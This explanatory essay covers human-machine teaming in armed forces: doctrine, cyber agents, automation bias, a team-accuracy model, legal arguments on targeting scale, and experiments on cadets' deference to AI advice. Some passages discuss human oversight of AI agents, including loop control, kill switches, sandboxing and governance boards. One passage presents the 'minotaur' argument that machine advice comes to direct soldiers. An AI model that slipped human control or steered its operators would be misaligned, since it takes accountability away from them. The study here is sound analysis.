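# Human-machine teaming in armed forces: the operating concept, its validation and its effects on military judgement

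## What armed forces mean by human-machine teaming

Human-machine teaming means dividing a military task between people and machines so that each depends on the other's work to complete it. The people may be pilots, infantry soldiers, intelligence analysts or a general's planning staff, and the machines range from small drones to software on a server. A human-machine team can be as small as one person and one machine. American and British forces have begun to write the idea into their operating concepts, which state how a force intends to fight and form the basis for its organisation, training and equipment.

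### From paired aircraft to a general idea

The idea began in aviation, under the name manned-unmanned teaming. The crew of a US Army Apache attack helicopter could receive video from a drone flying ahead and, with later equipment, steer the drone or its camera from the cockpit. That let the crew look over a ridge without crossing it. By 2016, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work was promoting a much broader version of the idea as part of the Third Offset Strategy, an attempt to use AI and autonomy to make up for the precision weapons that China and Russia had acquired.

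In Britain, the Ministry of Defence set out a general version of the idea in May 2018 in *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18). A joint concept note guides the development of all the services together. The ministry extended the term beyond vehicles to headquarters and cyber operations, and argued that advantage would go to the force with the most effective human-machine teams, regardless of who owned the newest or most expensive algorithm.

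The main illustration of human-machine teaming comes from chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won a tournament open to any mix of people and computers, against grandmasters who also had machines. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the amateurs' better process. This is weak evidence about war, because chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole position. Chess engines have also improved so much since then that a human partner adds little. The example supports only the narrower claim that the strength of a machine alone and the strength of the pair are separate quantities, and that the human share can shrink as the machine improves.

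The British ministry limited its note to narrow AI, meaning software optimised for specific tasks, and warned that its assumptions would no longer hold if machines approached general intelligence. In *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, the US Army's personnel staff (HQDA G-1) and the Joint Special Operations University (JSOU) treat widespread use of general AI as a "strategic certainty" and ask how the Army must redesign the way it develops leaders. If they are right, the British note's assumptions will stop holding, as the ministry warned.

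In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) tried to clarify the terms. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit, after three workshops with officials and technologists. They use "human-machine collaboration" for improving thinking tasks, above all decision-making, and "human-machine teaming" for carrying out a wider range of complex tasks in physical space. Under these definitions, a planner testing a scheme against software is an example of collaboration, while a squad advancing behind a robot is an example of teaming. They accept that the most advanced applications combine the two.

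Armed forces do not keep to this distinction. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments on AI for battle management, which is thinking work, under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (Nellis Air Force Base, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 2026). The distinction is still useful because a robot that drives into a ditch has plainly failed, whereas a poor recommendation can look just like a good one until somebody acts on it.

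### Robots, command posts and agents

The most visible form of human-machine teaming puts robots and aircraft beside people. The US Army's Rapid Capabilities and Critical Technologies Office planned to field a first human-machine platoon in fiscal year 2027, according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. Ground robots and drones would join armoured and infantry units and make first contact with the enemy in place of soldiers.

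How many machines one soldier can handle depends on how much attention each one needs. The UK Ministry of Defence drew on 2016 trials by its own scientists and the company Qinetiq, in which operators could manage four or five systems at once if none needed concentrated attention. They could keep watching four video feeds, but flying one drone through complex terrain under threat took all of an operator's attention and left the other systems unwatched. In other trials, one operator handled 80 or more aircraft when the swarm appeared to the operator as a single unit.

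In command posts the machine is a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or recommends an action that a person may accept or reject. The Maven targeting system is one example. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (Joint Capability Concept Note 1/25, 2025) proposes three such aids for staffs. One would map the people and groups who matter to an operation and estimate how they might respond. Another would suggest "decisive conditions", the situations a force must bring about to reach its goal. The third would follow the staff's planning conversations through speech recognition, record the reasoning, point out inconsistencies and interject when a plan touches on law or policy. The ministry based all three on research suggesting that developers could plausibly build them, but none has a record of use.

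AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal, are the newest addition to human-machine teams. US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends Army networks and attacks those of adversaries, already had AI tools to help its staff. One of them, GHOSTCREW, predicts attack paths and recommends actions to red teams, the specialists who attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* presents it as a way to give junior operators the insight of veterans. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, has since told reporters that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived.

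That April the command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build agents and give each one a work role that a human already holds, such as data engineer or host analyst. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the Pentagon's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, Eubank described how the agents are trained and used. Each agent has a job qualification record, like a soldier's. It trains to the human standard, goes on a mission while a person watches, delivers results and retrains after a mistake. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported that by October the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents and was exercising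 them in an isolated sandbox before letting them onto the Army's network.

In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026), Eubank also said that an agent could complete in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, the agent does about three months of the officer's work in a day, and the command's machine teams check in with their human teams daily. The figure covers only the machine's speed. Without also knowing how many errors the work contained and how long a person needed to find them, nobody can tell how much the officer and the agent gain together.

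### An operating concept, not a purchase

An operating concept can lead to wide changes in an army. In 2022 the US Army adopted Multidomain Operations, a concept for combining effects across land, air, sea, space and cyberspace. The Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026) reports that the service established new capstone doctrine, changed its training, restored the division as the principal tactical formation and chose to give up older equipment and surplus headquarters. American doctrine treats human-machine teaming as part of this larger concept, not as one of equal rank. The larger concept calls for robotics and AI to reach formations at scale, with command and supply arrangements that keep pace.

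The Army's guidance places the soldier at the centre and calls war a human contest of wills, while the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 aims at an "AI-first" force, in the words of the U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon*. Sampson (2026) reported in *LaNeve to industry* that the Army renamed its Futures and Concepts Command as US Army Futures and Autonomous Systems in October. The new name is weak evidence of a new way of fighting. Better evidence would be that the Army had settled questions no manufacturer can answer for it: who does which task, who may overrule whom, how units reorganise, and what everyone does when the machine stops working.

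In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence offered a rule of thumb for dividing tasks between people and machines. Whether a machine can do a task depends more on how easily someone can write down the task's rules and measures of success than on how much mental effort it takes a person. Machines are therefore suited to sorting and searching large bodies of structured data, and people to ambiguous situations. The ministry's example of an ambiguous situation is an assault through a city, where a soldier must judge whether a figure with a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up. Part of this guidance is now dated, because the ministry listed complex unstructured data among machines' weaknesses, and Task Force Lexington now helps staff draft situation reports with AI.

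Kaushal and colleagues advise forces to find bottlenecks, delegate to machines as much as possible and move people to the edge of what machines can do. The ministry had warned against a similar approach, automating whatever is possible and leaving people the rest, because it expects the result to be cheap and brittle. The main question in this disagreement is whether the remaining tasks make a workable job for a person. People who handle only the hard cases still need to understand the ordinary ones, which they may no longer see.

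Both British notes keep people in control. Risk remains a human responsibility in the 2018 note, and in the 2025 note a person keeps overall control and accountability. Under the 2018 concept, many operators could draw on a shared pool of drones, with preset limits on what each operator may do. For example, an operations-room watchkeeper may, with permission, briefly turn an aircraft's camera towards a target to orient the pilot, but may not fly the aircraft.

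Army Cyber Command distinguishes a person "in the loop", who in the usual sense of the term approves an action before it happens, from one "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. In August, Eubank said that humans were both in and on the loop. By October, all work had a human in the loop, and a governance board was deciding, task by task, whether an agent might later work unsupervised. The command intends to reduce its guardrails in steps, but it also has a reason to hurry. After an exercise in which a simulated adversary used AI to launch repeated attacks, Eubank asked how defenders could stop being "limited by human speed", Breaking Defense reported.

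An operator can lose authority in practice without any change in the rules. The 2018 note warns that software could filter information until only one option looks rational. The operator would still have the right to refuse but would lack the information to justify refusing. The ministry calls this an illusion of a human-made decision.

Human-machine teaming also changes how staffs and units are organised. British land doctrine advises a commander to direct no more than five subordinate groupings, and a force with many machines per person strains that limit. The UK Ministry of Defence proposes varying the machines' autonomy as the risk changes. It describes this as the future form of mission command, in which leaders state their intent and trust subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Kaushal and colleagues expect staffs to shrink where software takes over their functions, but they caution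 that repair and supply could create new jobs that are hard to automate. The ministry also wants smaller headquarters, but mainly because long-range missiles and cyberattacks make large, fixed ones easy targets. Anyone measuring whether AI has made a headquarters smaller will have to separate these two causes.

According to the 2018 note, complex automated systems are likely to fail suddenly at the limits of their abilities, where a person would still cope, if imperfectly. It relies on people to catch these failures, but also reports that monitoring holds attention poorly and that a disengaged operator struggles to become alert in time. Its remedies are early warnings and interfaces that keep people searching and exploring. The 2025 note adds fallback modes that work with little or no data, and asks units to practise switching to them in exercises. Project Griffin, the Army's pilot programme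 for defensive cyber agents, builds recovery into the software. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) lists an audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function. An undo function can reverse a change to a firewall setting, but not a missile strike.

### Between a tool and an autonomous weapon

Kaushal and colleagues distinguish a team from a tool by whether the human and the machine change each other's behaviour. Artillery is a tool because its crew can predict what a gun will do, and the gun produces no information or behaviour of its own that the crew must account for. A drone that classifies targets forms a team with its crew because the crew's rules of engagement limit what the drone does, and the drone's classifications change what the crew decides next.

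A fully autonomous weapon lacks this mutual dependence, since people take no part after designing and starting it. The boundary is less firm than the definition suggests, because teams need some autonomy in their machines to work at speed, and Kaushal and colleagues concede that teaming can be a step towards more. The word "autonomous" is also confusing. The UK Ministry of Defence observes that in technical usage even a landmine can qualify, because it reacts to the world without supervision. In ethics and law the word implies an agent that can make its own decisions, and the ministry holds that no machine within the era of narrow AI has that kind of autonomy.

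This last point supports an objection to the vocabulary of teaming. Members of a human team answer to one another and to the law, but a machine cannot stand trial or feel obliged to a comrade. Calling it a teammate may therefore lead people to treat it as something that can take the blame. Usage at Army Cyber Command shows how easily people start to describe machines as if they were human colleagues. General Eubank has described treating each agent "just like a human operator", with a work role and a qualification record, but also says that humans carry all the risk and that no agent has authority to assume any.

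Defenders of the term can reply that "team" describes only how people and machines work together, and that a drone that changes what its crew does next needs some word other than "tool". That is reasonable, but if "team" does not cover responsibility, each force must state separately which person answers for which act of the machine. In 2018 the British defence ministry called for mechanisms to demonstrate "meaningful human accountability" but did not specify one.

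Chinese military writers discuss similar ideas under the term intelligentised warfare. China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, describes intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing, Elsa Kania found officers who valued human-machine collaboration much as Western officers do. Some of them also expected combat to become too fast for human thought. Kania judged that China's forces wanted to keep machines controllable but might be less reluctant than American forces to take people out of the loop. These texts record what officers expected years ago and are a poor guide to what units do now. Kaushal and colleagues assume that China can match Western technology, and they hope the trust that British and American forces place in junior leaders will give the West an edge. Their guide gives reasons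 for this hope but does not test it.

### The vocabulary of relying on a machine

All these arrangements depend on when a person follows the machine. The UK Ministry of Defence names four things that shape trust: how well people understand a system, how predictable it is, how often they have seen it work, and the context of use. Repeated success builds confidence in a good system, but it can also lead people to stop checking. Only context, which the ministry compares to driving more carefully on an icy road, concerns when to doubt the system. Researchers use more exact terms, which are explained below with invented examples.

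| Term | Meaning | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants | An analyst stops checking vehicle identifications because the software was right all week |
| Commission error | Acting on wrong machine advice | An air-defence crew fires at a friendly aircraft that the software labels a missile |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the machine gave no alert | A watch officer disregards a boat in plain view because no alarm sounds |
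| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgement or another person's | A supply officer drops an accurate fuel forecast after a single bad week |
| Calibrated reliance | Following a machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong | A planner accepts the software's route, except where a scout reports a fallen bridge |
| Cognitive offloading | Handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself | A staff officer has software summarise forty reports and reads only the summary |

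Automation bias does damage in two ways, through commission errors and omission errors. Cognitive offloading is not an error in itself, since using any map or calculator involves some.

Calibrated reliance depends on which of the software's answers a soldier overrules, as well as how many. Suppose software answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a vehicle is hostile and gets 90 right. A soldier who overrules ten answers is relying on the software as often as it is right. If those ten are exactly the software's mistakes, the pair scores 100. If the soldier picks them at random, on average nine of the ten will have been correct and the pair will score 82, which is lower than the software's score alone.

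## What theory predicts when a machine shares the judgement

A machine can improve a person's judgement by catching their mistakes and by taking over routine work so that they have more attention for hard questions. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study of AI in command systems, expects the second benefit in targeting. Software that reviews sensor feeds, classifies targets and ranks them would leave the staff free to interpret the situation and judge the risks. Much of the benefit disappears if the person can no longer tell when the machine is wrong, and research on automation gives several reasons to expect that.

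### Ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic source, a short paper on people who run automated industrial processes. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony in this sense as a solution that makes the problem bigger. Designers automate a process partly to get rid of human error. But they automate the easy parts and leave the operator with the hard ones, which become even harder because the operator no longer does the easy ones.

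In air defence, for example, an operator who has identified every aircraft on the radar all morning knows which airliner is late and which track keeps dropping out. One who takes over only when the software meets an ambiguous track has to work that out first, with less time to do it. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a summary for safety practitioners, adds that the tasks left to the operator may not form a coherent job, and suggests letting the division of work between human and machine change with the situation.

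In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. The operator has to handle failures the designers did not foresee, often with skills that have faded from lack of use. Strauch, in a later article that reuses the title, credits Bainbridge's paper with predicting problems that went on to cause accidents, and considers them still unresolved. The military case is worse because an enemy will look for inputs that make the software fail, whereas nobody is trying to fool the operator of an industrial plant.

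Monitoring also weakens situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Pfaff takes these three levels from the engineer Mica Endsley. A person watching a screen can still know what is happening, because the software displays each enemy tank and its position. Understanding what it means and predicting what comes next depend largely on working with the information, for example by asking why the tanks have stopped short of a river. Pfaff warns that operators who delegate this work may no longer understand how the system reaches its conclusions, and so fail to notice when its output no longer suits the situation.

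People also check a machine less when it is consistently accurate. Drawing on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, Pfaff reports that people's attention wanes when they only monitor a system, and that they tend to trust a generally reliable system even when they know it sometimes fails. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, and that a system that fails more often is typically safer because it keeps people alert. *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025), an Australian National University report on decisions to go to war, describes a slower effect in which people who accept computer output without question become less likely to use and maintain their own expertise.

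Checking an accurate machine less often is partly sensible, since most checks find nothing wrong. The claim that a more reliable machine is more dangerous is harder to accept, because such a machine also makes fewer mistakes for people to miss. Simple arithmetic shows when the claim holds.

### A model of a two-way choice

Suppose a soldier and a machine each judge whether a vehicle is hostile. The soldier alone is right with probability h and the machine alone with probability m. Their errors are independent, so the soldier is equally likely to be wrong whether the machine is right or wrong. If the two agree, the team keeps that answer. If they disagree, exactly one is right, because there are only two answers. The soldier then accepts the machine's advice with probability a if it is right and b if it is wrong.

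The team can reach a correct answer by three routes:

- Both are right, with probability hm.
- The soldier is wrong, the machine is right and the soldier accepts its advice, with probability (1 − h)ma.
- The soldier is right, the machine is wrong and the soldier rejects its advice, with probability h(1 − m)(1 − b).

Adding these gives the accuracy of the team:

hm + (1 − h)ma + h(1 − m)(1 − b)

The table shows three cases for a soldier who is right 80% of the time when working alone and accepts 10% of wrong advice (h = 0.8, b = 0.1). The numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements of soldiers.

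| Machine alone (m) | Right advice accepted (a) | Team accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.882 | Better than the soldier, worse than the machine |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.828 | Better than either alone |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.954 | Better than either alone |

Applied to 1,000 vehicles, the top row means that the soldier and the machine are both right on 720. Only the machine is right on another 180, and the soldier accepts its advice on 90 of those. Only the soldier is right on 80, and stands firm on 72. The team therefore gets 882 right, while the machine would get 900 right by itself. To beat this machine, the soldier would have to accept more than 60% of its correct advice when they disagree.

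In the middle row, the same soldier, with the same habits, gains from a much worse machine. The team using that machine still makes more mistakes than the team in the top row, so the gain is not a reason to buy the worse machine. It does affect the case for keeping the soldier in the decision. On accuracy alone, a force with the better machine should either train the soldier to accept more of its correct advice or let the machine decide.

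A team can outperform both its members only if the soldier accepts right advice more often than wrong advice. If the soldier cannot tell the two apart, a equals b and the formula reduces to am + (1 − a)h. This is an average of the two separate accuracies, so accepting more advice across the board can never raise the team above its better member. To tell right advice from wrong, the soldier needs something the machine lacks, such as a radio call from a patrol that has just driven past the vehicle, or knowledge of the kinds of mistake the machine makes.

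As machines improve, it gets harder for the team to outperform the machine alone. If the machine's accuracy rises from 0.9 to 0.98, the soldier in the bottom row, who accepts 90% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice, brings the team's score to 0.975, slightly below the machine's own. The soldier judges advice as well as before, but the machine now makes so few errors that occasionally overruling it when it is right loses more correct decisions than correcting its errors gains.

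In this model, algorithm aversion is a low a and automation bias is a high b. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence and overlook algorithm aversion. The objection is fair, and only experiments can show what values a and b take in soldiers.

The model can also be used to test the claim about reliable machines. One team has a machine that is right 99% of the time and a soldier who accepts all its judgements. The other has a machine that is right 90% of the time and the attentive soldier from the bottom row. Over 1,000 vehicles, the inattentive team makes 10 mistakes and the attentive team makes 46. If the enemy introduces decoys that cut both machines' accuracy to 60%, and neither soldier changes behaviour, the inattentive team makes 400 mistakes per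 1,000 vehicles and the attentive team makes 124. With these figures, the attentive team does better overall once the decoys affect more than about 12% of decisions. The reliable machine is therefore more dangerous only where its accuracy can fall sharply without the person noticing, and an enemy has a strong incentive to cause such a fall.

Two of the model's assumptions often fail in military work, and the independence of errors fails more easily. A soldier and a machine looking at the same blurred image or decoy tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, the soldier in the bottom row is also wrong about every vehicle the machine gets wrong. The team's accuracy then drops from 0.954 to 0.89, below the machine's own 0.9, because the soldier catches none of the machine's mistakes and still rejects some of its correct advice. Showing the machine's answer before the soldier has formed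 a view can have a similar effect. Asking the soldier to answer first protects independence but takes time.

Time pressure affects other terms in the formula. A hurried soldier is less accurate alone and has less chance to work out which advice is wrong, so a and b move closer together. Pfaff likewise argues that stress in combat reduces people's capacity to vet the software's output. If the soldier accepts 70% of the advice in disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, a team with the 0.9 machine scores 0.87. The formula also counts a right answer as correct even if it arrives too late, and it gives every mistake equal weight, although a commander would not treat a missed supply truck and a destroyed ambulance as equal.

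### Can a record of success justify trust in a plan?

The model assumes that every choice has a right answer that somebody can eventually find out. Pfaff argues that this is true for some military software but not for the rest. When a classifier labels an object as a tank, an operator can check the sensor data, so past accuracy is an adequate basis for trust. The operator has nothing to check a plan or an estimate of the enemy's intentions against in advance. Even afterwards the result is ambiguous, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and a plan that worked may have done so for reasons unrelated to why the software recommended it.

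Pfaff borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data usually helps to find it. A mystery, such as what an enemy commander will do next, may stay unresolved however much data a staff collects. The usual case for trusting software, known as computational reliabilism, relies on four kinds of evidence: tests of whether the model is correct, its robustness in varied circumstances, its record of success and failure, and expert judgement of its assumptions. Pfaff objects that a good record reveals little about the process that produced the outputs, so it gives little assurance in a new situation.

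Pfaff illustrates the danger with a program that distinguished huskies from wolves in photographs very reliably. Researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. The example supports the argument but also weakens the contrast on which the argument rests, because the program was a classifier. A record of recognising vehicles in summer is poor evidence of how the same software will perform in winter.

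A commander's experience is not a safer test. At Vicksburg in 1863, Ulysses S. Grant left his supply lines behind and crossed the Mississippi without a secure line of retreat. This went against accepted principles, and General Sherman did not see the possibilities that Grant saw, but the city fell. A staff that accepted only plans resembling past successes would have rejected this one. Pfaff concedes that Grant may have gambled, so even a victory does not prove that the judgement behind it was good.

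The best reply is that commanders face the same difficulty with human planners, whom they trust anyway. Pfaff accepts much of this: commanders already use tools they do not fully understand, because those tools are calibrated and their users work in a professional culture of checking and challenge. Much of a plan also consists of puzzles that a staff can check, such as whether a bridge will carry a tank or how long a column needs to reach a river. Pfaff reports that Scale Donovan, a planning platform based on a language model, cannot calculate movement rates, so its figures would be guesses. An officer with a map can catch that mistake before anybody moves, and developers can add a calculator.

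Evaluators can also score predictions in groups. If software gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes shows whether the software's stated confidence can be trusted, though not whether any single forecast was sound.

Pfaff's argument is strongest where the record comes from peacetime. Large wars are rare and enemies adapt, so most of the scored plans and forecasts will come from exercises, and nobody can be sure that a good score will carry over to war. Pfaff would therefore judge how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its environment. The measures include whether displays show uncertainty, whether explanations account for the evidence, and whether decisions improve with feedback. Staff would score these repeatedly and watch the trend. This could expose faults that are not visible in a success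 rate, such as a display that makes a guess look certain. The original problem remains, because officers would still rate plausibility by their own judgement, and Pfaff accepts that nobody can fully assess a decision before carrying it out.

### When every strike is lawful

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany are concerned with what happens when the software works and every target is lawful, so better accuracy would not answer their argument.

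International humanitarian law forbids some attacks, but it does not require a force to carry out every attack it permits. Forces also hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the capacity to strike every lawful target. Shereshevsky and Shany argue that decision-support systems weaken this last limit, which brings what a force can do closer to what the law allows. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year, about 180 times as many.

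The law's proportionality rule does not prevent this, because it compares the expected civilian harm of each attack with that attack's expected military advantage. Suppose each strike is likely to kill one civilian and passes that test. A hundred strikes would then kill about 100 civilians, and 18,000 strikes about 18,000, though no single decision would be less lawful. A lower error rate does not offset the larger number of targets either. In the earlier model, the best team makes 46 mistakes per 1,000 decisions and the unaided soldier makes 200. Over a year, the soldier would make about 20 mistakes on 100 targets, while the team would make about 840 on 18,250.

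Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, and it depends on target-finding having been what limited the number of strikes. If a force is short of aircraft, munitions or officers to approve strikes, a longer list of targets does not by itself produce more strikes. It may even let commanders choose targets that put fewer civilians at risk. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, reports a related argument that faster and wider analysis of information could help forces obey the law and reduce the danger to civilians. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE argues that, until there is data to the contrary, nobody can rule out that AI will help commanders apply the law.

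Shereshevsky himself raises the hardest objection to the restraint argument, which is that in a city war between bitter enemies, a force without such software might still strike as widely as its people could manage. Air forces burned whole cities in the 1940s without software. If hostility drives the destruction, taking away the software would change little. The restraint argument is therefore most convincing for forces that have weapons to spare and whose analysts' capacity used to limit their strikes. For those forces, Shereshevsky suggests presuming a software-assisted strike unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that somebody would have to define high value, and that a defender could exploit the threshold by placing more of its forces among civilians.

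### Who directs whom

Shereshevsky and Shany assume that people still decide which targets to strike. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, doubt that this will last. The defence analyst Paul Scharre popularised the centaur as an image for human-machine teams, with a human head directing a machine's body. Sparrow and Henschke expect many military teams to resemble the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a man's body, because a machine will make the decisions and people will carry out its instructions.

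The argument starts from the observation that software has advanced faster at planning and calculation than robots have at handling objects or crossing rough ground. Civilian employers already divide work this way. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms decide what to collect and from where, and people fetch it. An army could likewise let software choose the targets while soldiers haul and load the guns.

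A machine can come to direct soldiers without any commander handing over authority to it. A battlefield assistant that combines data from drones, satellites and helmet cameras will often have more information than the soldier it advises. Once it is usually right, a soldier who ignores it puts comrades at risk. Sparrow and Henschke expect its advice to acquire the force of orders, first psychologically and then perhaps institutionally. They suspect that some automated guns that shoot down incoming rockets already form minotaurs, teams in which the machine directs the human, because the operator who must authorise each shot is unlikely to overrule the machine.

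The two-way model supports this part of Sparrow and Henschke's case. A person who is less accurate than the machine, and cannot tell its good advice from its bad, does best by always accepting it. Competition adds pressure to defer to the machine, because a force that pauses for human judgement may lose to one that does not. Sparrow and Henschke also see a moral case for minotaurs, because faster and better targeting would save friendly lives.

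They concede that the contrast is overdrawn, because real teams will mix both patterns, and that whether a team counts as a minotaur depends on where one draws its boundary. For example, an AI squad leader might answer to a human officer, and an AI general to elected politicians. They also grant that being sent into battle by a machine is in some respects like being sent by a human superior, since soldiers already accept orders that may get them killed. Their comparison of software with robots dates from 2023 and becomes weaker as robots improve, though they warn that the same advances could also make machines better at command.

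In the US Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast debate with Sparrow, Scharre agreed that a machine should take over some tasks once it performs them better, but argued that others may require a human for ethical reasons, however well the machine does. Forces can decide which tasks belong in each group. He also said that Kasparov now sees people's role in chess as that of a shepherd who picks the right system for each job. A commander could likewise decide which questions go to the software, and deferring to its answers on those would not amount to taking orders from it.

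*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the strongest example of a person deferring to a machine while remaining in charge. US Navy pilots launching an F/A-18 from a carrier keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot watches closely, remains responsible and flies the mission afterwards. Kahn argues that AI could extend this pattern, with machines handling technical detail while people spend more time on higher-level choices such as complying with the law of war. But the launch is a brief, repeatable task with an obvious measure of success. An assistant that sets a squad's objectives would take over the kind of choice Kahn wants to leave to people.

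According to Sparrow, the promise that machines will do the routine work and leave people the interesting parts is a sales pitch. Whether it comes true depends on what a force does with the time it saves. Pfaff cites a report that the fire-support staff of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to do with 20 people what had taken significantly more people during the Iraq War. This is evidence of saved labour, which the Army could use to scrutinise targets more closely, reduce its staff or handle more targets. If software halves the work each target needs but the number of targets triples, the same staff has a third of the previous time for each target and needs half of it, so it has to scrutinise each one less.

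## Experiments and surveys on whether soldiers follow machine advice

The model of team accuracy used invented acceptance rates. Three recent experiments tested how cadets or serving personnel respond to machine advice. American cadets identified aircraft, Israeli personnel decided whether to approve strikes, and Australian cadets decided whether to shoot a person on a screen. None found widespread deference to software, but two of them tested advice that was wrong half the time, which people have good reason to ignore.

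### Identifying aircraft at West Point

The American experiment reuses a task that Horowitz and Kahn gave to 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024). Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it, and the results fitted that expectation. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice, people with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most experience.

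Horowitz and Kahn thought the public was a reasonable substitute for the military here, because identifying aircraft is a fairly junior job and they saw no reason why soldiers would do it differently from civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested that assumption. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

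Each participant learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They then did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, a teammate offered its own identification, and they could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They varied the correctness of the advice separately, so it was wrong about half the time under every description. In about one round in nine, the teammate gave no advice.

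The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals appear to include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also modelled the wrong-advice trials alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it. This gave rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

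Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but they accept that the experiment cannot prove this. Cadets were not assigned to West Point at random, and the two groups differed in other ways. Cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so many members of the public may have been doing little more than that, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice simply because they could recognise the aircraft.

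Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice after controlling for the other factors, which is some evidence against this explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, because a person who guesses every time will get four or five right almost 20% of the time.

The comparison is also difficult because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. By 2025, many young people had seen a chatbot make a confident-sounding mistake. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They concede that wider exposure to AI since 2022 accounts for part of the cadets' higher scores on knowledge and experience of it. Repeating the test with a new sample of young civilians would be cheap and would largely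 settle whether the gap in dates affected the results. The new sample could also correct two other mismatches, since the public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male, while the cadets were 72% male.

### What the aversion figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. The counts do not support their conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, and that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to take good advice.

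The analysis must include nearly every easy trial with AI advice, although the paper says it covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, which makes 1,180 trials, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine equally likely conditions. That gives about 524 easy trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516.

About half of the 516 trials, or 258, would have had correct advice. Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these (89%) as aversion, probably because they counted everyone who received correct advice and did not change their answer. If so, a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and then heard the AI agree, would count as having rejected its advice.

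If cadets were right as often as in practice, they already had the right answer in about 199 of the 229 cases. That leaves roughly 30 real rejections, out of about 59 occasions when the cadet was wrong and the AI was right. This estimate is fragile because the paper does not give the exact number of trials with correct advice, and a dozen more or fewer would change it considerably. Cadets may well have rejected half or more of the good advice they needed. On about 199 other occasions, the cadet was right and the AI was wrong, and cadets abandoned their right answer on 20 of them, or 10%. On these figures, they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

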